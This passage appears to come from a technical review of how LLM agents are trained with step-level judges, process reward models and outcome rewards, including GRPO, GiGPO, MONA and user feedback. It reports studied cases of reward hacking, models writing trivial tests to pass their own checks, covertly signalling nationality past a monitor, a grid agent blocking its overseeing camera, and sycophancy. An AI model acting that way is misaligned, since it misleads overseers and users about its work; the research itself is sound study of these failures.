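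Step labels are useful only if they lead to better choices. Fan and colleagues tested whether they do by having judges pick one of eight attempts at each GAIA task. The first method takes the first attempt that the judge considers successful overall. The second takes the attempt with the largest share of steps labelled correct. The third uses the overall verdict to narrow down the attempts and the step labels to choose among those that remain.

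| Judge | Overall verdict | Share of correct steps | Verdict, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Step labels alone helped the two weaker judges and hurt the three stronger ones, but using them after the overall verdict helped all five. The percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which implies a test of 53 tasks, so the three losses and two of the five gains from combining step labels with the verdict each amount to a single task. The gains of seven and eight tasks for Qwen's thinking version are more convincing.

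For comparison, taking the most common answer among the eight attempts gives 49.1%, with no judge at all. Perfect choices would give 77.4%.

The judges' scores also depend on their instructions. The judges normally followed the benchmark's rule that a later step is wrong as long as it depends on an earlier mistake. When they judged each step independently, the score of DeepSeek's thinking version fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini's from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek's ordinary version scored two tasks higher.

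### Newer models and the step that went wrong

Most studies of more recent models test only whether they can find where a failed run went wrong. *CatchBench* (2026) had language models name the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs and compared their answers with human labels. GPT-5.5 did best, at 45%, and eight models scored between 33% and 45%. These runs averaged fewer than nine steps, so the models had far less to search than the annotators of LongRCA Bench, who were in exact agreement 40% of the time on runs of 156 steps. However, CatchBench cut steps off at 1,500 characters, which may have hidden some evidence.

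*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested models on trajectories with a deliberately inserted error, so the faulty step was known. Claude Sonnet 5 identified it 57.2% of the time, and the older GPT-4.1 58.8%. When they were wrong, both models mostly chose a later step, typically eight steps after the error. They seem to detect the consequences of a mistake more easily than the mistake itself. Training on these wrong judgments would penalize a step that may have been a sensible response to a bad situation.

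Both models did 6 to 8 points worse when they also had to name the type of error and explain their choice in the same answer. Using a stronger model seems to matter more than using a cleverer procedure, though. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested several ways of prompting judges and found that replacing the model with GPT-5 improved all of them, up to 49% on one set of short trajectories. On long trajectories, SOAP, a method that doesn't use a prompted judge, was still more accurate than any of the GPT-5 judges.

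### Comparing whole trajectories

Judges that struggle to find the decisive step might still recognise the better of two complete attempts. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of tool-use trajectories. The worse trajectory often contains a subtle fault, such as continuing with the original plan after the user has changed the request. Choosing at random would give 50% accuracy.

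| Judge | Average | Hard planning over several turns | Refusing unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 45.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 50.7% | 36.2% | 49.5% |

No judge did well in every category, and the averages hide large differences between categories. GPT-5 was the best at recognising a proper refusal but did no better than guessing on the hard planning tasks. These two categories contain only 51 and 73 pairs, so their figures are imprecise. The small Qwen3-4B averaged within about 1 point of GPT-5, which suggests that general ability alone does not make a model a good judge of trajectories.

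Judges remained accurate on inputs shorter than about 4,000 tokens, but several fell below 50% accuracy on inputs longer than 32,000. Accuracy declined more steeply for judges that compare two trajectories than for reward models that score one at a time, probably because the judges have to read both at once. Developers with long trajectories therefore have a practical reason to compare single steps or short segments.

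The benchmark's own labels come mostly from AI. Three language models scored each trajectory, and another model had to confirm the order of each pair. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs independently, and their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 across categories. This doesn't measure how often they agreed with the AI labels, so some of the AI judges' apparent errors could be errors in the benchmark.

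### Biases that more data will not remove

A judge's biases, unlike its random errors, do not average out over many pairs. The best known is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever option comes first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs of chat answers. Current judges may be more consistent, but Plan-RewardBench and MUSIC still present every pair in both orders and average the results.

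Averaging removes the advantage of coming first but does not recover the lost information. Suppose a judge picks the first option regardless of its content in a share $b$ of cases, and is right with probability $q$ in the rest. Its average accuracy is

$$\frac{b}{2} + (1-b)\,q,$$

so with $b = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$ it falls from 80% to 74%. A developer who is building training pairs can do better by keeping only the verdicts that stay the same in both orders.

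Judges can also mistake activity for quality. In Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues describe an "effort bias", where judges prefer an agent that makes needless tool calls to one that answers directly. They also found judges rewarding agents that repeated a failed call unchanged, as if retrying fixed the problem. They do not report how often either happens. The GAIA test showed a related effect. All five judges chose worse attempts when the selection rule used the number of correct steps instead of the proportion of steps that were correct, because counting favours longer attempts. The difference was two to four tasks out of 53.

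AI judges differ in how lenient they are. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges on deciding whether answers were accurate. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors, 97% were lenient, compared with 82% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 39% for DeepSeek V4 Pro at their default settings. All three models judged at least 93% of the answers correctly, so judges with similar accuracy can still err in opposite directions.

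A judge can also be far too strict. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that flagged 99% of faulty trajectories but also every clean one. Its F1 score, a common summary of detection accuracy, was still 0.85 because about three quarters of the test trajectories were faulty. If only one trajectory in 20 were faulty, the model would be wrong about 19 out of 20 of the trajectories it flagged.

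The evidence that AI judges prefer their own style is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, but considered their data too limited to establish a bias. The risk of this bias is greatest when one model writes the candidates, labels them and evaluates the trained agent, as Gemini did in much of the MUSIC experiment. Plan-RewardBench avoids part of the problem by using different models to write and to label its trajectories.

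### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that chooses between two options is often right by chance. If it can identify the better option in half the pairs and picks at random in the rest, it will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku have about that accuracy on ToolPRMBench's pairs of actions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared AI judges' explanations with those of people. On pairs of chat replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right reply for reasons that did not match the human ones in 26% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. In some of these cases, the judge may have found real faults that the human critic had not mentioned. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer.

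Two small models became more accurate judges when they were rewarded for matching human explanations as well as human choices, compared with rewarding the choice alone. A similar approach might help with agent steps, where the explanation could name the policy or tool result that makes an action wrong. People would have to write those explanations, which takes longer than picking a winner.

### Cost, evidence and human labels

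AI judges are much faster than people. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which a judge cut evaluation time from 86 hours to about two. A 14-billion-parameter model in *trajectory-judge* took about 10 seconds per trajectory, while LongRCA's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes, though their trajectories were very long. With a judge that fast, a developer can relabel data after every round of training, which keeps the labels from going out of date.

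The same 2024 work found that simple judges agreed with human experts about 70% of the time, and that judges that work as agents agreed about 90% of the time. *AJ-Bench* (2026) supports the second finding. On its 516 trajectories from search, data and screen-based tasks, judges that could act in the environment consistently beat those that only read the transcript. For example, if an agent reports that it has changed a booking, such a judge can check the booking itself instead of relying on the report.

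By checking the environment, a judge can see what has happened so far, but not what an action will lead to. A developer could let the attempt continue and show the judge the rest. Lang and colleagues did this in Education Dialogue, but training on the resulting labels worked no better than training on the judge's guesses. Education Dialogue is a conversation task without irreversible actions, so later evidence may be more useful where an early mistake has a clear and lasting effect.

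Human labels can also be used to train the judge instead of the agent. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a judge on 800 labelled trajectories from AgentProcessBench, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The benchmark contains five attempts at every task, so the judge may have already seen some of the tasks in those 200. If most of the gain carries over to new tasks, a few thousand carefully labelled steps could improve the labels on millions of others.

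## Training on final outcomes and user reactions instead

If agents can learn enough from final results, developers may not need step-level preferences. The best-known support for this view came in January 2025 from R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. DeepSeek's technical report listed PRMs among the approaches that had not worked. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, because AI labels were not good enough and human labels did not scale. A learned PRM also led to reward hacking and needed retraining. PRMs helped rank finished answers and guide search, but DeepSeek judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

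Defining a step is hardly a problem for agents, because their steps are separate tool calls, clicks or messages, but the doubts about labels also apply to them.

### Rewarding attempts relative to their group

R1 was trained with GRPO, which makes $N$ attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$, with final reward $R_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}.$$

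Every step in the attempt gets the same advantage. Training makes actions with positive advantages more probable and actions with negative ones less probable.

Suppose the airline agent makes eight attempts to help a customer whose basic economy ticket doesn't allow changes. The correct result is to decline the change.

| Attempts | Action at step 3 | What follows | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
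| 3 | Check the fare rules | Decline the change | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Check the fare rules | Rebook anyway | 0 | −0.77 |
| 4 | Rebook at once | Finish the job | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. In the fourth attempt, the fare check gets the same penalty as the forbidden rebooking that followed it. But the check's average advantage over all four attempts that included it is +0.77, so training still reinforces it.

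Outcome training also avoids an error that can arise when preference pairs are built from rollouts. In the earlier example with hidden fares, most pairs favoured rebooking at once, although checking first succeeded more often overall. A method that averages rewards favours checking first. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the weights but still favours checking first in this example.

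If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This seriously limits training on long jobs that the agent almost never completes.

### Comparing actions from recurring states

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences to recover step-level comparisons without extra rollouts. Their method, GiGPO, finds states that recur within a group of attempts and collects the actions taken from each one. It then computes a second advantage from the rewards that followed those actions and adds it to GRPO's:

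$$A(a_t) = A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega\, A^{\text{step}}.$$

In the flight example, all eight attempts share the state at step 3, so without discounting, the second advantage there equals the first. Only the four attempts that checked the fare rules reach the next state, and three of them succeed. Their average reward is 0.75, so rebooking anyway gets a step advantage of −1.73, while declining gets +0.58. With $\omega = 1$, the forbidden rebooking has a total advantage of −2.51 and the harmless check before it has −1.55, so GiGPO penalizes the rebooking more but still penalizes the check.

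Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with eight attempts per task. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs. Both group methods in the table divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

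GiGPO added about half a second to training iterations that took six minutes. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised its WebShop scores by another 2.4 points with both models. On hard tasks, the division can give a rare success too much influence. For example, a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65.

GiGPO defines a state more loosely than the definition used so far, treating two steps as the same state if the environment shows the same thing, regardless of how the agent got there. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a shopping agent opens the wrong item, returns to the search results and then opens the right one. GiGPO compares the two choices because both start from the same page, although by the second visit the agent has learned that the first item is wrong. GiGPO also ranks opening the wrong item above going to the next page of results,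 because the first attempt later recovered and the attempt that turned the page failed, even though turning the page may have been sensible.

In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred during training, partly because the untrained agent kept looping through the same states. Conversations with customers rarely repeat word for word, so a developer needs a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. If no states match, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. *STAPO* (2026) reuses GiGPO's grouping of states, and *State2State* (2026) uses GiGPO to test whether a new preliminary training stage still helps when the later training already assigns credit to steps.

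For tasks where states seldom recur, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn step rewards from pairs of better and worse trajectories. A scorer is trained on these pairs with a multi-turn DPO loss. Each action's reward then depends on how much more probable it is under the scorer than under the agent's previous version. In SOTOPIA's social simulations, this method raised goal scores by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o.

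### How much outcomes can reveal in theory

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives the most direct theoretical argument that step labels are unnecessary. It considers a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward. A learner fits a reward for every step so that the rewards in each trajectory sum to its total, then uses the fitted rewards as step labels.

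One might expect this to fail because the learner could give too much credit early in a trajectory and too little later, and still get the total right. But other trajectories reach the same middle state by different routes. If the error varies between routes, some of their totals will come out wrong. With enough data, the learner can therefore evaluate a policy $\pi$ using the fitted rewards. With high probability, the error in its estimated total reward is at most a constant times

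$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so.

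Importantly, the result uses coverage of single actions rather than whole trajectories. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain action. A trajectory made up of those actions is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely under the new policy. But if many routes pass through the same states, each action may still be only about twice as common under the new policy. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels need at most polynomially more data than step labels, and prove similar results for trajectory-level preferences and DPO. A polynomial increase can still be large. For a job six times as long, the bound requires 216 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.

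This advantage largely disappears for an agent whose state is its whole transcript. The last state contains the whole trajectory, so covering every state and action means covering every trajectory, which brings back the factor of a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that add one token at a time. The guarantee is more useful where different histories lead to the same state, an assumption GiGPO makes. The guarantee also applies only to data collected in advance, whereas GRPO collects new attempts throughout training.

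The theorem also assumes that the total reward includes everything that matters. If the airline cares about a fare check but the final score doesn't account for it, no number of trajectories will reveal the check's value.

A second result concerns step rewards estimated by rollouts. For any reference policy $\mu$, the advantages along the trajectories of a policy $\pi$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = J(\pi) - J(\mu),$$

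where $J$ is a policy's average total reward. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, maximising the sum of advantages leads to the best policy. Adding up the values $Q^\mu$ instead gives no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a task where this produces a policy that scores at least a third of a point below the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Step checks before outcome training

Developers of agents can combine the two kinds of training. Xiaomi's phone agent, described in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), first learns to imitate recorded steps, then trains on rewards for single steps, and finally trains on complete attempts.

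In the middle stage, the agent writes 16 responses to the same recorded situation, and a series of checks scores each one:

1. A program gives −1 to a response that it cannot parse or run.
2. Other programs give −0.5 if the action is invalid, does not match the training label, or comes without the required reasoning fields.
3. A language model gives −0.5 if the reasoning conflicts with the situation or does not fit the action.
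4. A response that passes every check gets 1.

The checks stop at the first failure, so the compute-intensive judge runs only on well-formed responses. The team chose this over a weighted sum of separate scores because such scores are hard to put on a common scale. All 16 responses start from the same state, so the stage provides step-level comparisons without human raters or a live phone. But like Agentic-DPO, the check against the label can penalize a good action that differs from the recorded one.

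In the last stage, the agent attempts several thousand tasks on emulators and real phones, and each turn is assigned the advantage of the whole attempt. The finished agent completed 72.0% of tasks on RealMobile, the team's own benchmark, which uses real phones and commercial apps. The published results cover only the finished agent, so they do not show how much the step checks contributed.

Hu and colleagues find that developers of agents for graphical interfaces increasingly combine several kinds of reward. They estimate that tasks typically take 50 to 200 steps, usually with a reward only at the end.

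### What the final result leaves unjudged

An outcome check covers only what its designers thought to measure. If the airline's check compares the final booking with the correct one, it can miss that the agent skipped a fare check, acted without the customer's consent, or emailed the itinerary to a stranger. Some requests, such as those for advice on whether an early flight is worth the lower fare, have no single correct result to compare with.

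Developers can add some of these requirements to the score. RealMobile divides each task into smaller goals, usually three to six, but gives a score of zero if the agent takes a listed forbidden action, such as messaging the wrong person or making an unauthorized payment. If this score were used as a training reward, it would discourage known violations, but it would penalize every step of the attempt equally. A rule applied to individual steps is more precise. For example, a program can search the airline agent's log for a fare lookup before each rebooking and penalize only the rebookings that lack one. Deciding whether the customer consented usually requires a person or an AI judge.

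RealMobile also includes 16 tasks where the agent has to refuse a costly or irreversible action, or recognise that a request is impossible. Xiaomi's agent succeeded at 43.8% of these, compared with 80.5% of the complex planning tasks. The best models tested reached 62.5% on the 16 tasks. An agent can therefore be good at completing tasks but worse at recognising when it should not proceed, though these results do not show that outcome training caused the weakness.

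### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Even a carefully designed outcome reward can teach an agent to use early steps to make later ones score well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent this by keeping later results out of each step's reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on

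$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t,a_t) = r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must judge the action without seeing what it actually leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer recognises the value of each step.

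Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings designed to tempt an agent. Both received the same reward for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. It scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. With MONA, it earned a lower training reward but scored higher on the hidden tests.

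In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and critically for an English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA-trained model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

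The third setting was a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees the box go in, but the agent can block the camera and collect a second reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's published data, that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while agents trained with MONA never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

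When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on rollouts by a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned, because a favourable tone still led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision. IPR and Math-Shepherd, described earlier, also label steps by what happens in rollouts. If the final score has a loophole, their step labels will favour actions that lead to it.

MONA conflicts with Lang and colleagues' argument that raters need to see where a conversation leads before they can judge it. A MONA overseer who wrongly thinks a fare check is a waste of time will teach the agent to skip it, and no later result will correct the mistake. In return, the developer gets an agent with no training incentive to follow plans the overseer does not understand. In the grid world, the method still worked with quite noisy approval if the agent could plan a few steps ahead.

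Replacing perfect approval with a learned model can hurt performance. In small pilot experiments with Heath's best learned overseer, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so lack of training probably explains much of the failure.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance whenever the overseer cannot see the value of the best strategy in advance. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. MONA also does not address cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

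### What users' reactions reveal

Deployed agents also get feedback from their users without extra labelling. Users accept or undo edits, interrupt the agent and tell it what it got wrong, often long before the job is finished.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described training on such reactions in a September 2025 blog post. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

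$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Together these figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions as before, with far fewer unwanted ones.

Tab's suggestions are single steps that users judge within seconds. An agent's mistakes often take longer to show, as in the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, so a user who interrupts may be reacting to the result of a much earlier step.

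Xiaomi's team has annotators replay such failures, including some from anonymised logs of real use, find the first key error, and supply the right action with a short reason. The mistake and its correction start from the same state, so they could form a step-level pair. The team instead trains the agent to imitate the correction and keeps the mistake in the history of later steps, so that the agent also learns to recover. A user's correction can serve a similar purpose. A customer who says "No, the evening flight" identifies both the mistake and a better action.

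Most reactions are less informative. A programmer may accept an edit without reading it, or reject a good one because it arrives at a bad moment. Customers also cannot object to what they do not see. A customer with a basic economy ticket will probably be delighted if the agent rebooks it at once, so training on satisfaction would teach the agent to break the airline's rule. Farquhar and colleagues describe the related problem of sycophancy, where chatbots learn to tell users what they want to hear. MONA cannot prevent that either, because each flattering reply wins approval in a single step.

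Users also rarely see two alternatives, so developers have to compare reactions from different people in different situations. Suppose the airline agent usually checks the fare rules for complicated bookings and usually skips the check for simple ones:

| Booking | Satisfied after a check | Satisfied after rebooking at once | Share of bookings checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated | 60% | 50% | 80% |
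| Simple | 90% | 85% | 20% |

In both rows, customers are satisfied more often when the agent checks the fare. But if the two kinds of booking are equally common, 66% of all customers whose fares were checked are satisfied, compared with 78% of the others. A developer who looked only at these totals would train the agent to stop checking. Choosing the action at random for some customers would remove this bias, but the agent would then sometimes break the airline's rules by rebooking a real customer at once.

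## How training exploits errors in the substitutes

Developers usually check a judge or a process reward model by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels on a fixed set of transcripts. This measures the scorer's accuracy on the behaviour in those transcripts, but training against the scorer changes the behaviour. The policy produces more of whatever scores well, whether the work is good or the scorer overrates it. An error that affected one transcript in a hundred before training can affect almost all of them afterwards. Gaining a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

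A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test is only a rough guide to how well it will work as a training target. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, training with judges at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, replacing a rule-based answer checker with a far more accurate model raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* gives the same warning about scorers that guide search or choose among finished attempts.

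### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the airline agent looks up the fare rules and acts on them in 99% of jobs, and 60% of those jobs succeed. In the other 1%, it skips the lookup and falsely tells the customer that the fare allows the change, and all of these jobs fail. A noisy judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of jobs. A biased judge is right about every job with a lookup but wrongly approves every job without one. On current transcripts, the noisy judge is 80% accurate and the biased judge is 99% accurate.

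With RLHF's penalty for drifting, training ideally multiplies the reference probability of each behaviour by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its average score. The biased judge gives lookups an average of 0.6 and false assurances 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ratio of false assurances to lookups becomes

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\; e^{(1-0.6)/0.05} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\; e^{8} \approx 30.$$

The noisy judge gives lookups an average score of $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$ and false assurances an average of 0.2, so training on its scores removes the false assurances.

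| | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy before training | 80% | 99% |
| Jobs with a false assurance after training | Almost none | 97% |
| Average score after training | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Jobs that succeed after training | 60% | 2% |
| Judge's accuracy after training | 80% | 3% |

Random errors shrink every difference in quality by the same factor. If a judge accepts bad work with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects good work with probability $\rho^-$, regardless of anything else about the work, its average score $\tilde r$ for work of true quality $r^*$ (0 or 1) is

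$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

The noisy judge multiplies the gap between lookups and false assurances by 0.6, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.36. The gap keeps its sign, and the noise averages out with enough attempts. More attempts don't correct the biased judge, which still gives false assurances a 1. Doubling $\beta$ to penalize drifting more strongly would limit false assurances to 36% of jobs, but it would also limit how much the agent can improve.

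*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) produced both effects by adding artificial errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors and some systematic errors that rejected correct answers delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. For example, when the checker rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

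Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the checker approved any response with a certain polite opening, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When it approved any response with a keyword associated with programming, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model switched to writing code with made-up outputs. The damage depended mainly on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to accompany correct answers. The overall error rate was a poor guide to the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse.

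Random noise can also harm training. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although a Qwen model with 40% flipped still reached 72% on a mathematics test, only 4 points less than without noise. But a systematic error can be fairly harmless if the policy does not learn to trigger it. In one of the coding studies they reviewed, incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems.

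### Three ways to exploit step scores

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model for mathematics without human labels or known answers. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. Their best reward model writes an analysis of each step before judging it. They used its verdict on whole solutions to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training on known answers. However, small changes to the reward led to three kinds of exploitation.

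**Splitting steps.** In one version, the reward for a solution with $n$ steps, of which the scorer approves $k$, was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the scorer accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. Take a failed solution with three approved steps and one rejected step. Its average step score is 0.75 and its reward is 0.30. Splitting the three approved steps into nine raises the average to 0.90 and the reward to 0.36, although the mathematics has not changed. A plain sum of the step scores would triple, from 3 to 9.

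GRPO can turn this small gain into a large advantage. If half the attempts in a group earn 0.30 and the other half earn 0.36, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but needed 39 later. This version had the lowest accuracy of the four they tested.

**Merging steps.** Another version gave each step of a $K$-step solution $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, depending on the scorer's verdict. It then subtracted the average over all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation, and credited each step with the sum of these normalized rewards from that step on. Suppose one correct solution has a single step, another has ten, and the scorer approves every step. The rewards are 1 for the single step and 0.1 for each of the ten, so the average over the 11 steps is about 0.18. The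 single step is 0.82 above average, and the ten steps are each 0.08 below, which adds up to −0.82. After division by the standard deviation, the short solution gets an advantage of +3.16 and the first step of the long one gets −3.16. Without a penalty to prevent it, the model learned to put whole solutions into one step.

**Appending solved problems.** The third exploit worked even when the reward was based only on the verdict on the whole response. The model attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem it could already solve, and the scorer graded that problem instead. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Averaging step scores would also reward this, because six approved steps from another problem would raise the failed solution's average from 0.75 to 0.90. Rahman and colleagues prevented it by giving zero to any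 response with more than one final answer or with text after the answer.

These results come only from mathematics, where the model decides where each step ends. An agent cannot split a tool call by adding a paragraph break, but it could reread the same reservation several times, raising its average score with each harmless lookup. It could also combine several commands in one script that the scorer counts as a single step. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which an agent reruns the same test to satisfy a judge that looks for repeated repair attempts.

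### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of this exploitation on adding up step scores. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In the failed solution with three approved steps and one rejected step, the lowest score is 0. It stays at 0 if the model splits the approved steps or appends a solved problem. Merging steps can still raise the lowest score if the scorer overlooks the mistake inside the merged step.

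To use the idea with ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is largest for low scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 become about 0.001, 0.001, 0.199 and 0.001. The new scores add up to 0.20, close to the lowest original score, whereas the original scores add up to 2.9.

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on PRM800K's human labels, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step scores, training of the mathematics-specialised 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 25. The scorer gave high marks to planning steps, so the model learned to plan without solving the problems. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Using the minimum score instead raised the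 average to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on known answers, and matched the accuracy of that method in about 30% of the training steps.

Reward hacking started later with the minimum, but it still occurred. At training step 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies. The scorer rates each step without information about whether another follows, and a polite remark contains no error to penalize. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in all their experiments that relied on the scorer alone.

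Giving known answers for a random tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. That is 5 points higher than training on known answers alone, but the lead is less than a point without one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The two other models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points, with the gains spread more evenly over the benchmarks, so combining the two rewards probably helps. But when the team doubled the weight of the step scores for one of these models, training collapsed within five updates, after the model had started producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted.

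Scoring by the worst step may suit agents less well, because they repair many of their mistakes. Under this rule, an agent that opens the wrong page and then goes back keeps the low score for the mistake and gets no credit for the repair. Cheng and colleagues did not test agents.

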